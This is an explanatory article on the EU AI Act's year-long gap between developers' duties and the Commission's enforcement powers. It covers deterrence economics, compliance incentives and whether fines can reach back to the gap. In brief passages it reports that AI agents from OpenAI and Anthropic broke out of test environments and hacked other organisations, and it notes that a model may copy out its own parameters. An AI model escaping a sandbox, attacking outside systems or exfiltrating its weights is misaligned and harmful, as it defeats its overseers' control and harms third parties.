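# Do AI developers obey safety duties before anyone can punish a breach?

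## Where do AI developers owe duties that nobody can yet enforce?

An enforcement gap is a period in which a legal duty applies but no authority can yet investigate or penalise a breach of it. It arises when lawmakers make a rule binding before the regulator's powers begin. The clearest case in AI law ran in the European Union from 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026. During that year, the EU AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, bound the developers of new general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, may enforce these developers' duties under the Act, and it could not yet investigate or fine anyone for a breach.

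The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but that alone placed no duties on developers. Each rule binds companies only from its own application date. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set out three of these dates.

| Date | Developers' duties | Commission's powers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Begin for models that reach the EU market from this day on | None to investigate or fine |
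| 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Begin, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Begin to bind models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 | Extend to those older models |

The last row is an example of grandfathering, which exempts products already on sale from a new rule, either temporarily or permanently. A developer that released a model in July 2025 had two years to make it comply, while one that released a model in September 2025 had to comply immediately. Nobody could enforce that duty for another eleven months.

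Under Article 113 of the EU AI Act, the duties on developers of general-purpose models apply a year before the powers to investigate and fine them. In the current text, at ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the whole Act applies from 2 August 2026 unless the article sets another date. It sets 2 August 2025 for Chapter V, which contains these duties, and for the chapter on penalties, except Article 101. That article, which lets the Commission fine the developers, and the powers to investigate, in Articles 88 to 93 of Chapter IX, have no earlier date, so both apply from 2 August 2026.

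Lawyers had to work out for themselves that enforcement would start later than the duties. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025) gave this reading in March 2025, contradicting press reports and a set of Commission guidelines that had put the start of enforcement in August 2025. Two weeks before the duties began, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) settled the matter, stating that the Commission "cannot take any enforcement actions" in the first year but that the duties still applied. The Commission's one formal power during that year, available from August 2025, was to decide which models belonged in the Act's most heavily regulated class.

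### The duties and the powers

The Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model, in practice the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, wherever that company is based. Every provider must write technical documentation and keep it up to date, give the firms that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used in training, following an official template. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative within it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

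The Act imposes more duties on developers of the most advanced models, which it describes as carrying "systemic risk". It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. (The European Commission's rule of thumb for calling a model general-purpose is 10²³, a hundredth of that.) The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so this duty can arise during training, before there is any product. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission counts cyberattacks as reportable incidents, along with leaks of a model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model), including cases in which the model itself copies them out.

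Of these duties, the Act requires only the training-data summary to be public. Developers give the technical documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, only when the office requests it. Until August 2026, a developer that refused such a request risked no fine. Anyone judging how well developers obeyed during the gap can therefore spot a missing summary more easily than a missing risk assessment.

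Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require documents and other information, get access to a model to test it, and request corrective measures, up to withdrawing the model from the market or recalling it. The Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company that takes in €10 billion a year faces a maximum fine of €300 million. The Commission may fine only intentional or negligent breaches. It must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and hear the company before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice may cancel, lower or raise the fine.

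The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes a guide to the Act, lists four ways a developer can incur a fine: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information properly, refusing a measure the Commission has requested, and denying access to a model for testing. During the gap, a developer could commit only the first, because nobody could yet make the formal requests that the other three depend on. The institute thinks it "highly plausible" that breaking the rules also covers procedural lapses, such as failing to notify the Commission of a very large model.

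Outsiders also had to wait for the right to prompt the Commission to act. A firm that builds on someone else's model may complain about that model's developer, and a panel of independent scientists may alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. Both rights are in Chapter IX, so they began in August 2026, along with the powers they are meant to trigger.

### The Code of Practice

A duty to "assess and mitigate systemic risks" doesn't specify which tests a developer should run, or how often. The Code of Practice is meant to provide such details. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the Act's duties, and was drafted by thirteen independent experts with contributions from more than 1,400 participants. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies with models in the systemic-risk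 class. The Code adds no legal obligations, but it gives signatories an easier way to prove compliance. The Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and may count that in their favour when it sets a fine.

Most of the leading Western developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta thought the Code would hinder innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" with its AI rules, and that Google signed but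 also voiced misgivings about the rules. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also missing from the list.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. It must report to the AI Office what it does instead, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing suggests a "gap analysis", which compares the company's own measures with those in the Code. The FAQ also warns that developers outside the Code may face more requests for information and for access to their models. In August 2025 the Commission could not make either kind of request until the following year. Most of the benefits of signing also lay in the future, so a company that signed in the first weeks mainly gained the prospect of better treatment once the regulator had its powers.

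Signatories did get one benefit immediately. In its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission promised that the AI Office would regard them as acting in good faith if they did not carry out every commitment straight after signing. The Office would not consider them to have broken the Code and would "not reproach them for violating the AI Act". In the same answer, the Commission said it would enforce every duty in full, with fines, from 2 August 2026. The FAQ on signing contains a slightly weaker promise, that the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider such a company to have broken its commitments.

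It is hard to say how much this leniency mattered, since the Commission was promising not to reproach companies for breaches it had no power to punish. Still, a developer that expected to deal with the AI Office for years had some reason to want its first year judged kindly, and signatories learned from the promise that partial compliance would be acceptable for the time being. Developers outside the Code received no such promise. In its guidelines, the Commission offered them general support and asked any company that expected difficulty to come forward and say how and when it would comply.

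### Four situations that look alike

Commentators often use "grace period" for any time when a company need not fear a fine, which covers at least four different legal situations. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, uses it for the year in which the EU had no enforcement powers. DLA Piper's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) uses it for the two extra years given to older models, during which the duty did not yet apply to them.

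| Situation | Does the duty bind? | Can an authority investigate? | Can it fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The powers do not exist yet | Yes | No | No |
| A grace period suspends fines | Yes | Usually | Not until the period ends |
| The powers exist but go unused | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The duty itself starts later | No | There is no breach to look into | No |

Only the EU's year without enforcement powers is an enforcement gap in the strict sense. Developers knew that regulators could not make formal demands of them until 2 August 2026. South Korea's AI law suspends fines, which is a milder arrangement if officials can still investigate and question companies. If a regulator has powers but does not use them, as may happen under some US state laws on advanced AI, companies have to guess when enforcement might start.

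A postponed duty is different, because a company that does nothing in the meantime breaks no law. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Developers also have until August 2027 to provide training-data summaries for models from early 2025, so a missing summary for one of these models is not evidence of disobedience before then.

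The Commission has had its powers since August 2026 but has used them only lightly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. In October it sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments over the summer and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations of the two companies could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

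A power can also exist in law while nobody is in post to use it. One example is the EU's national authorities, which supervise AI systems, while the AI Office supervises models. EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would act as their single point of contact. Only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's think tank reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). To a company in one of the other nineteen countries, it may have felt much as if the power did not exist.

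### Why lawmakers leave a gap

The lawmakers gave their reasons for the calendar in the European Commission's *Recital 179*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. Because general-purpose models were advancing and spreading so fast, the lawmakers brought the duties for these models forward to August 2025, a year before the Act's general date. They also brought forward the rules that set up the supervisory bodies, so that these would be working by August 2026. They left the Commission's powers to investigate at the general date. On this reading, the gap between duties and enforcement arose more because lawmakers hurried the duties than because they were reluctant to punish. The gap was still deliberate, since Article 113 expressly delays the power to fine.

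The plan allowed time to write guidance, but the guidance was late. The Code of Practice was due by 2 May 2025 and missed that deadline (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). The experts published the final text on 10 July, 23 days before the duties applied. The Commission's guidelines on who counts as a provider, and of what, followed on 18 July, 15 days before the duties applied. If fines had been available from the first day, the Commission could have punished companies for falling short of standards published only weeks earlier. Some of the Code's security measures take longer than three weeks to put in place, and the FAQ on signing gives them as its example of why signatories might need time.

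The regulator also had to prepare. The AI Office says it spent the year building the "structures and competencies" it would need to use its powers. The Commission had to write procedural rules for evaluating models and conducting cases that might end in a fine. In its guidelines, the Commission noted that the field of external model evaluators was still developing and that their methods might at first be inconsistent, and it planned to allow for this when enforcing the rules.

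Another argument for having no enforcement powers is the wish not to punish honest mistakes, which is plain in the promise to treat signatories as acting in good faith. Article 101 weakens this argument because it already spares a company that broke a rule without intent or negligence. But negligence means falling below some standard of care, and in August 2025 the standard for testing an advanced model was a few weeks old, so an official would have struggled to say what a careful developer ought to have done by then.

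Most of these reasons would equally justify starting the duties later, as the EU has since done with its high-risk rules. But a duty without a penalty can still give the regulator information. Developers of the largest models had to notify the Commission from August 2025, so the AI Office could learn what was in training while it was still hiring. Such a duty may also help a claimant in a private lawsuit. The lawmakers wrote in Recital 179 that the Act's early bans on certain uses of AI should "have an effect on other procedures, such as in civil law", but they did not repeat this for general-purpose models.

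According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, most of the relevant developers "have signed and are implementing" the Code. During the year, the AI Office has received information from them and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which the Office and a developer discuss how the developer assesses and reduces the risks of its models, and how it could do so better. The Office regards these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and says it will use its formal powers when dialogue is not enough. It told developers that this approach would not change in August 2026, although the dialogues might become more intense.

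Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, confirms the tone, calling that year's supervision "very cooperative". He describes how the officials behaved, but it is harder to establish whether the developers did what officials asked of them in the dialogues, because the exchanges were confidential and the claim that companies "are implementing" the Code comes from the body that was coaching them. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, was blunter about the change in September 2026, when a journalist asked him about the escaped agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as saying at the briefing that the Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore".

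## When does a future penalty change what a firm does today?

During the EU's enforcement gap, a developer that broke the rules risked a fine only later, if at all. It might have obeyed anyway, out of habit or because customers wanted it to. The simplest account of why firms obey rules leaves out such motives. In it, a firm compares what it would pay to comply now with what a breach would be likely to cost it later.

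The standard version of this comparison comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if they expect to get more out of it than out of using the same time and resources in some other way. Becker wrote the value of an offence as

p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

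where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms, p is the chance of conviction, and U measures how much the person values each amount of money.

This becomes simpler for a risk-neutral firm, one that regards a 25% chance of losing €60 million as no better or worse than a certain loss of €15 million. By breaking a rule, the firm saves the cost of complying, c, and faces a chance p of a penalty of size F. It complies if

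c < pF

The product pF is the expected penalty. In Becker's model, the number of offences depends on the chance and size of punishment, and also on u, a term that covers everything else, including how law-abiding people are.

Becker's model has no term for a delay between offence and punishment. For fines, the effect of delay is easy to add. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime, points out that it always pays to put off paying a fine, whereas some people would rather get a prison sentence over with. A firm that owes €60 million in three years can use the money in the meantime, so the fine weighs less on it today. The condition becomes

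c < pF / (1 + r)ᵗ

with these symbols:

- c is the cost of complying, which the firm pays today.
- p is the chance that a breach will lead to a penalty the firm actually pays.
- F is the size of the penalty.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the firm marks down future costs and gains.
- t is the number of years until the firm pays.

The wait, t, runs until the day of payment, so it includes the enforcement gap, the investigation, the hearing and any court case. The chance, p, is the product of the chances at each step. If a regulator has a 50% chance of noticing a breach, and a 50% chance of turning a breach it notices into a paid fine, p is 25%. Fines can go unpaid even after they are issued. According to NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation*, US enforcement agencies have collected well below half of the fines they issued, and the Justice Department only 4%. A rich company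 with a large European business would probably find it harder to avoid paying.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has a yearly turnover of €20 billion, so the Act's 3% ceiling allows a fine of up to €600 million. Its lawyers think a fine of €60 million is more likely for the breach in question. They put the chance of this fine at 25% and expect that the company would pay it three years from now. Complying would cost €8 million today. These figures are invented.

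Without discounting, the expected penalty is €15 million, nearly twice the cost of complying. At a discount rate of 10%, it shrinks to €11.3 million (15 divided by 1.1³), and the company still complies. At 40%, it shrinks to €5.5 million, and the company doesn't. Complying and not complying cost the same at a rate of about 23%.

| Discount rate | Expected penalty if paid in 2 years | In 3 years | In 5 years |
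|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €12.4 million | €11.3 million | €9.3 million |
| 15% | €11.3 million | €9.9 million | €7.5 million |
| 40% | €7.7 million | €5.5 million | €2.8 million |

The company complies wherever the expected penalty is above €8 million. A gap like the EU's delays the penalty by another year, which cuts the expected penalty by about 9% at a 10% discount rate and 29% at a 40% rate. For a company with an ordinary discount rate, doubts about whether it would be fined would matter far more than the extra year. If the company thought the fine only half as likely, the expected penalty at a 10% rate would drop to €5.6 million, and it would stop complying.

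If the regulator can never punish what a company does before enforcement begins, the expected penalty for that conduct is zero at any discount rate. The company must still decide when to start complying, because a breach that continues past the enforcement date can bring a fine. How much it gains by waiting depends on whether the cost is one-off or recurring. If the €8 million is a one-off expense, a year's delay saves only the return on that money, which is €0.7 million at 10% and €2.3 million at 40%. If the company must spend €8 million every year, for example on testing new models, a year's delay saves the full €8 million. A small side benefit of complying early could therefore be enough to make a company bring forward one-off work, but not recurring work.

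### How impatient are AI developers?

Few companies report a discount rate near 40%. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, used transcripts of conference calls with analysts to collect about 7,000 figures from 3,000 firms in 20 countries. The discount rates averaged 3 percentage points above the firms' cost of capital, the return that their lenders and shareholders require. Large firms typically put their cost of capital between 7% and 10%, so discount rates of 10% to 15% are normal. A company with any of these rates would comply in the invented example.

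A developer in a race might be less patient. If it expects the first company to reach some new capability to take most of the market, money spent on getting there this year may be worth far more than the same money in three years. It may also doubt that it will still be in business when the fine arrives, which has the same effect as a higher discount rate. A firm that discounts at 10% a year, and sees a 21% chance each year of collapsing and never paying, gives a future fine about the same weight as a firm that discounts at 40% and is sure it will survive.

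A race can also make complying more expensive. Suppose safety tests delay a release by a week, and the new model would bring in a tenth of the invented developer's turnover. The delay would postpone about €38 million of sales. The company would lose only some of those sales for good, but even a quarter would exceed the €8 million it pays for compliance. This may be the more important effect of a race, since it applies to patient companies too.

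Developers and their backers pay for data centres that take years to earn back their cost, which is evidence against extreme impatience. If a data centre costs €1 billion and earns the same amount each year for ten years, a company with a 10% discount rate would build it for earnings of about €163 million a year, while one with a 40% rate would want about €414 million. Some developers may be optimistic enough about AI to expect returns like that, so heavy investment doesn't rule out a high discount rate. But developers who gave no thought to what happens in three years would be unlikely to invest this way.

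Gormsen and Huber also found that the margin between discount rates and the cost of capital was larger at firms that faced little competition, the opposite of what one would expect from the race argument. But it was also larger at firms with financial constraints or unusual risks of their own, which describes many young AI companies. Most firms changed their discount rates less than once in five years, so a race that intensifies within a year or two may hardly affect the official rate.

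A developer's official discount rate may not determine how it responds to a future penalty, though. Some large energy companies apply different rates to different divisions, and a developer could likewise be more patient about data centres than about paperwork. A product team with a launch date next month may see a possible fine in 2028 as someone else's responsibility, whatever rate the finance department uses. Developers don't publish how they make such decisions, so this is a guess.

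### What can bring compliance forward

Some duties take so long to prepare for that a developer can't wait until enforcement begins. If a developer needs 18 months to build a secure system for storing its models, it must start by February 2025 to be ready for enforcement on 2 August 2026. That is six months before the duty applies. Writing a summary of training data might take a few weeks if the developer kept good records. A developer that cares only about avoiding a fine could therefore start work on the first duty before it applies and on the second shortly before enforcement begins.

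Complying can also pay for itself. Let b stand for what a firm gains from complying, whatever the regulator does. The condition is then

c < b + pF / (1 + r)ᵗ

In the invented example, a company with a 40% discount rate would comply if b came to a little over €2.5 million. If b is larger than c, the company would comply without any threat of a penalty. Firms that build products on a model need its documentation and may not buy access without it. Insurers and investors may ask what tests a developer has run before they take on its risks. Good security protects the model, which is probably the most valuable thing the developer owns. A public summary of training data does less for the company that publishes it, and may help copyright holders decide whether to sue.

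Lawsuits work like a second penalty, with its own likelihood, size and delay. Someone harmed by a model can sue before the Commission's powers begin. But the threat of a lawsuit applies only to duties whose breach could injure someone able to sue, and a late notification to the AI Office rarely would.

Many firms also obey without calculating the expected penalty. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) telephoned compliance officials at 233 US firms in industries where the Environmental Protection Agency had recently announced a penalty against a polluter. Only 42% of the officials recognised the case from their own industry, although 89% could recall some penalty against another firm, and 63% said their firm had taken some action after hearing of one. The researchers concluded that most firms were already complying for other reasons,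 such as reputation and a sense of duty. News of a penalty mainly reminded them to check their routines and reassured them that competitors weren't saving money by cheating.

Thornton and colleagues suggest that learning of a requirement can be enough to make a firm act, just as a driver in an unfamiliar city slows down at a speed-limit sign without checking how often the police fine people there. If frontier developers behave this way, they will comply from the application date, even though no one can yet punish a breach.

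The comparison has limits. The surveyed firms were subject to environmental laws with a long record of enforcement, so their habits may have come from penalties imposed years before. The officials were also describing their own conduct, and about 70% of the facilities had fewer than 100 employees. In the first year of the AI Act's duties, no developer had the reassurance of seeing a rival punished. Thornton and colleagues quote Chester Bowles, the wartime head of US price controls, who estimated that 20% of people would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would comply as long as the government caught the 5%. This is an official's rule of thumb, but it suggests why a gap before enforcement could make firms that began by complying less willing to continue.

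### Why a firm might wait

A firm that spends money to comply with a rule can't recover it if lawmakers later drop the rule. If the firm waits, it may avoid the expense altogether. Economists call the value of that chance the option value of waiting.

In the invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that the EU will abolish the duty before enforcement starts in a year's time, and that the company can't be fined for the year in between. If it complies now, it pays €8 million. If it waits, it has a 70% chance of paying €8 million a year later, which at a 10% discount rate is worth €5.1 million today. Waiting therefore saves an expected €2.9 million, of which €0.7 million comes from paying later and €2.2 million is the option value.

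Even if a rule survives, the chance that it will change or be delayed can give companies a reason to wait. A company that designed its tests in the spring of 2025 risked having to redo them in July, when the final Code of Practice came out. The EU's later decision to postpone its rules for high-risk systems also benefited companies that had put off preparing for them, and others may have concluded that it is better to wait.

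The option value of waiting is smallest when the spending would be useful under any likely version of the rules. For example, a revision is unlikely to make secure storage for a model's parameters pointless, whereas a form that follows an official template is worth little if the template changes. But a company that waits until the last few months to start a big job may have to pay more for rushed work or miss the deadline.

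### Certainty, severity and speed

Since the eighteenth century, writers on punishment have distinguished its certainty, severity and speed. The evidence of deterrence is strongest for certainty. Nagin concludes that the likelihood of getting caught deters people much more than the harshness of the punishment. One of the studies he relies on resembles a test of an enforcement date. In Florida, offenders face adult courts and heavier penalties from their eighteenth birthday, a date they know in advance. Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending at that age and found almost none. However, teenagers who commit crimes may not know or think much about sentencing law, while large AI developers employ lawyers to do so.

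The severity of a penalty can still matter. Nagin also cites a study of California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could mean 25 years or more in prison. People with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one, a modest reduction given how severe the threatened sentence was.

Becker's model can explain why certainty matters more than severity only if offenders like risk. For a risk-neutral offender, doubling p and doubling f have the same effect. Nagin offers another explanation: an arrest brings shame and the loss of a job or friends, however light the sentence. For a company, the equivalent might be the fall in its share price when a regulator announces an investigation. In an enforcement gap nobody can open an investigation, so a firm faces neither this loss nor the fine.

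Researchers know much less about how the speed of punishment affects deterrence. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, surveyed scholars who had published on crime in leading journals. Nearly half thought speed played a major role in deterrence, but 35% knew of no evidence on the question, and another 22% called the evidence scarce.

Dušek and Traxler studied speed cameras in Říčany, a town near Prague. At first, officials recorded offences before they had approval to send tickets, and then fell behind, so some drivers got their tickets up to three months late. Later, the researchers had the office's software process tickets in random order, so that some went out within four days and others after two to four weeks. Drivers who got a ticket after four weeks or more were 7% to 9% less likely to pay on time, but the delay had no reliable effect on how they drove.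 Speeding fell by more than a third after a ticket, whether it came quickly or slowly.

This careful study can't settle how a three-year wait affects a company. The fine for a minor offence was about $40. At a discount rate of 10%, a three-month delay lowers its present value by less than a dollar, so the formula predicts almost no change in driving. The drivers had also received a ticket, while a developer in the gap has seen nobody punished. The result on payments may be more useful. Dušek and Traxler think that a late ticket led drivers to expect weak enforcement if they didn't pay. A long gap could similarly lower developers' estimate of p, in addition to lengthening t.

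Other work on the speed of punishment gives mixed results. *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (2020) describes a laboratory experiment that varied both when participants learned whether they would be punished and when the punishment came. Dušek and Traxler report that immediate punishment and the most delayed punishment deterred equally well in that experiment. They also mention a study of Italian regions that linked slower courts to more crime, and a Czech reform that sped up criminal cases but had only weak effects. A well-known programme for people on probation in Hawaii seemed to show that quick punishment works, but it also made punishment more certain, and later trials elsewhere failed to repeat its success.

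None of these studies of speed is about companies. On corporate crime more generally, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of laws, inspections and penalties. The researchers could calculate 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, and most rested on fewer than ten studies. Weaker research designs tended to find larger effects. *What Works* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis by some of the same researchers, covered 58 studies. Of the strategies regulators used alone, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and it did not do so consistently. Regulatory policy includes inspections, which a regulator can't carry out during a gap.

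Researchers disagree about whether a law changes corporate behaviour on its own, the question most relevant to the gap. Simpson and colleagues found that laws modestly deterred firms, but only in studies that compared firms at a single point in time, which can't easily separate cause from coincidence. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), a handbook chapter that draws heavily on the same body of research, concludes that passing new laws against corporate crime is ineffective on its own. It finds some evidence that fines work, but only in the short term and only when they are very high. If so, the severity of a penalty may matter more for companies than for people.

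*Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies that followed companies over time, notes that firms rarely face criminal sanctions and mostly deal with regulators and civil courts. This is another reason evidence about burglars and drivers is a poor guide here. The review also found that some companies break rules repeatedly, many do so occasionally, and others never do. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the habits of one or two could easily look like an effect of the law.

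### What developers should do if the model is right

The condition leads to different predictions for different duties. These predictions assume that firms doubt whether a regulator will impose look-back penalties, which are penalties imposed after enforcement begins for conduct during the gap. If firms expect such penalties, they should meet the cheapest duties first, starting on the application date, because even a small expected penalty exceeds a very small cost.

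1. **Cheap public duties bunch at the enforcement date.** Developers should publish their training-data summaries, which are quick to write and conspicuous if missing, shortly before 2 August 2026. If they published them with each new model from August 2025, they either feared look-back penalties or had some other motive, such as habit or reputation.

2. **Slow-to-build duties start earlier.** Developers should set up security systems and procedures for assessing risk well before August 2026, and in some cases before the duties apply. It would count against this prediction if they began such work only after the Commission had its powers.

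3. **Firms meet duties with private benefits regardless.** Documentation that customers need, and protection against the theft of a model, should look much the same before and after both dates. A sudden improvement in August 2026 would suggest that the benefits were smaller than the costs.

4. **Duties that lawmakers may change wait longest.** Where a postponement or a rewrite looks likely, firms should hold back most on spending that only the current version of the rule requires. Recurring costs should wait longer than one-off costs of the same size, since each year of delay saves the full amount.

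## Can a developer be fined later for what it did during the gap?

The AI Act doesn't settle whether the Commission can fine a developer for a breach that began and ended before 2 August 2026. No court has ruled on the question, and the Commission's procedural rules and its guidance on the new powers don't address it. A breach that continued past that date is much easier to punish.

### The text of the Act

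The doubt arises because the Act's penalties chapter applies from 2 August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", which covers fines for these developers (Future of Life Institute, *Article 113*, a copy of the current text).

On one reading, the Commission can fine breaches committed during the gap. Article 101 allows a fine when the Commission finds that a developer infringed the relevant provisions of the Act, and it sets no earliest date for the infringement. A developer that ignored its duties in December 2025 had already infringed the Act, and Article 101 only has to apply when the Commission imposes the fine. The developer also had fair warning, because the EU published the Act, including the ceiling on fines, in July 2024.

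On the other reading, the Commission cannot fine a developer for a breach in December 2025, because the fines did not yet apply. Lawmakers also delayed Article 101 on purpose. A weaker argument for this reading is that the delay was pointless if the Commission could punish a whole year of breaches as soon as the delay ended, but the AI Office needed that year to prepare, whichever breaches it might later pursue.

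The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets the rules for cases that may end in a fine, but it neither includes nor excludes conduct before August 2026. It gives the Commission five years to fine a developer, counted from the day of the conduct, or from the day the conduct stops if it was continuing or repeated. The five years don't start on 2 August 2026, but this is only weak support for look-back penalties, because the Commission can't use procedural rules to give itself a power that the Act withholds.

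The Commission's other statements are just as inconclusive. It promised not to "reproach" signatories of the Code of Practice for early shortcomings. That promise would matter more if the Commission could later fine companies for that year, so officials may have had such fines in mind. However, the Commission also promised to enforce the duties with fines "from 2 August 2026 onwards", which suggests that it wouldn't fine earlier breaches. Its FAQ on its new powers confirms that developers had to comply during the gap, but doesn't mention fines for those that didn't.

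Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, write that developers of new models must publish a training-data summary or face potential penalties "once enforcement begins". This could mean that developers can be fined for failing to publish during the gap, or equally that they can be fined only if their summaries are still missing when enforcement begins.

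### Back-dated penalties in European law

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights bars courts from convicting anyone of something that was not an offence when they did it, and from imposing a heavier penalty than the one applicable at the time. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the Commission, contains both bans and adds that offenders should benefit if the law later becomes more lenient.

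Both articles concern criminal offences, whereas the Commission's fines are formally administrative. That distinction probably wouldn't help the Commission, because the European Court of Human Rights considers the nature of an offence and the severity of the possible penalty, as well as how the law classifies the offence. The EU's Court of Justice has long applied the ban on back-dated penalties to fines in competition law, where the Commission also investigates and fines companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares one of the AI Office's powers to competition procedure, in which companies can offer to change their behaviour to end an investigation.

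A developer would struggle to argue that it had committed no offence, since its conduct already broke the Act. It would do better to rely on the Charter's ban on penalties heavier than the one "applicable" at the time, because under Article 113 no fine for these developers was applicable until August 2026. The Commission could reply that the ban exists so that people can foresee the consequences of their actions, and that developers could have read Article 101 a year before the gap began.

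The Commission would find its best support in *Dansk Rørindustri*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2005. The case concerned a cartel of companies that made district heating pipes. After the cartel had ended, the Commission published new guidelines for calculating fines and used them to impose higher fines than its earlier practice suggested. The Court agreed that the ban on back-dated penalties could apply to such guidelines, but it upheld the Commission's approach because companies should have foreseen that fines might rise. However, the Commission could already fine companies up to 10% of their turnover throughout the cartel, and raising a fine within an existing limit is a smaller step than imposing one for a period when the Commission had no power to fine.

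In *ThyssenKrupp Nirosta* (2011), the Court considered a fine for a steel cartel. The treaty that banned the cartel had expired in 2002, and the Commission imposed the fine in 2006 under a newer regulation. The Court accepted this, holding that the Commission's power to act must exist when it acts, while the offence and the penalty depend on the law at the time of the conduct. The old treaty had also provided for fines, so the change did not leave the company worse off. A developer could argue that its case is different because no fine was available for its conduct during the gap.

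*Toshiba* (2012) concerned a cartel in high-voltage electrical equipment that had affected the Czech market before the Czech Republic joined the EU in 2004. The Court held that EU competition law did not cover those earlier effects, even in a case opened after the country joined. It explained that new rules of procedure normally apply at once to any open case, but new rules of substance normally don't apply to the past unless their wording, purpose or structure clearly requires it.

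Under *Toshiba*, the Commission can probably use its investigative powers to ask about the gap, because these are rules of procedure. A possible fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be harder to describe as mere procedure. A fine for a breach that ended during the gap looks doubtful under the three cases, since the Court has accepted later fines where some fine already applied at the time of the conduct. But none of these cases involved a penalty that lawmakers had announced in advance and then delayed, so the Court could still side with the Commission.

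American courts start from a similar presumption. Barbara Landgraf was sexually harassed at work. The harassment was already illegal, but federal civil rights law did not let victims claim damages for it until Congress changed the law while her case was on appeal. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to apply the change to her case. It held that a new law should not attach new legal consequences to past events unless Congress clearly wants it to, and that setting an effective date is not enough to show this.

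That reasoning would favour developers, because Article 113 does little more than set dates. But there is an important difference: AI developers knew that fines were coming and how large they could be, whereas no published law provided for the damages when Landgraf was harassed.

### Finished and continuing breaches

Suppose a developer released a model in October 2025 without a training-data summary and withdrew it on 31 May 2026. If the withdrawal ended the breach, the Commission can fine the developer only if Article 101 covers conduct during the gap. It would then have five years to do so, until the end of May 2031. A formal request for information would restart the five-year period, up to a maximum of ten years in total, not counting any time the case spends before the Court of Justice.

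Suppose another developer released a model on 1 October 2025, kept it on sale, and published the summary only on 1 December 2026. It broke the rule for four months after the Commission gained its powers. The Commission can therefore fine it for those months, without having to penalise earlier conduct, if the breach was intentional or negligent. The five-year time limit for imposing a fine runs from 1 December 2026.

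The second developer could still dispute the size of the fine. Its breach lasted 14 months, ten of which fell in the gap, and Article 101 requires the Commission to consider how long a breach lasted. At an invented rate of €1 million a month, the fine would be €14 million for the whole breach, but €4 million for the part after the powers began. Under its guidelines for competition cases, the Commission multiplies part of the fine by the number of years the breach lasted. If it did the same here, the months in the gap could add a lot to a large developer's fine.

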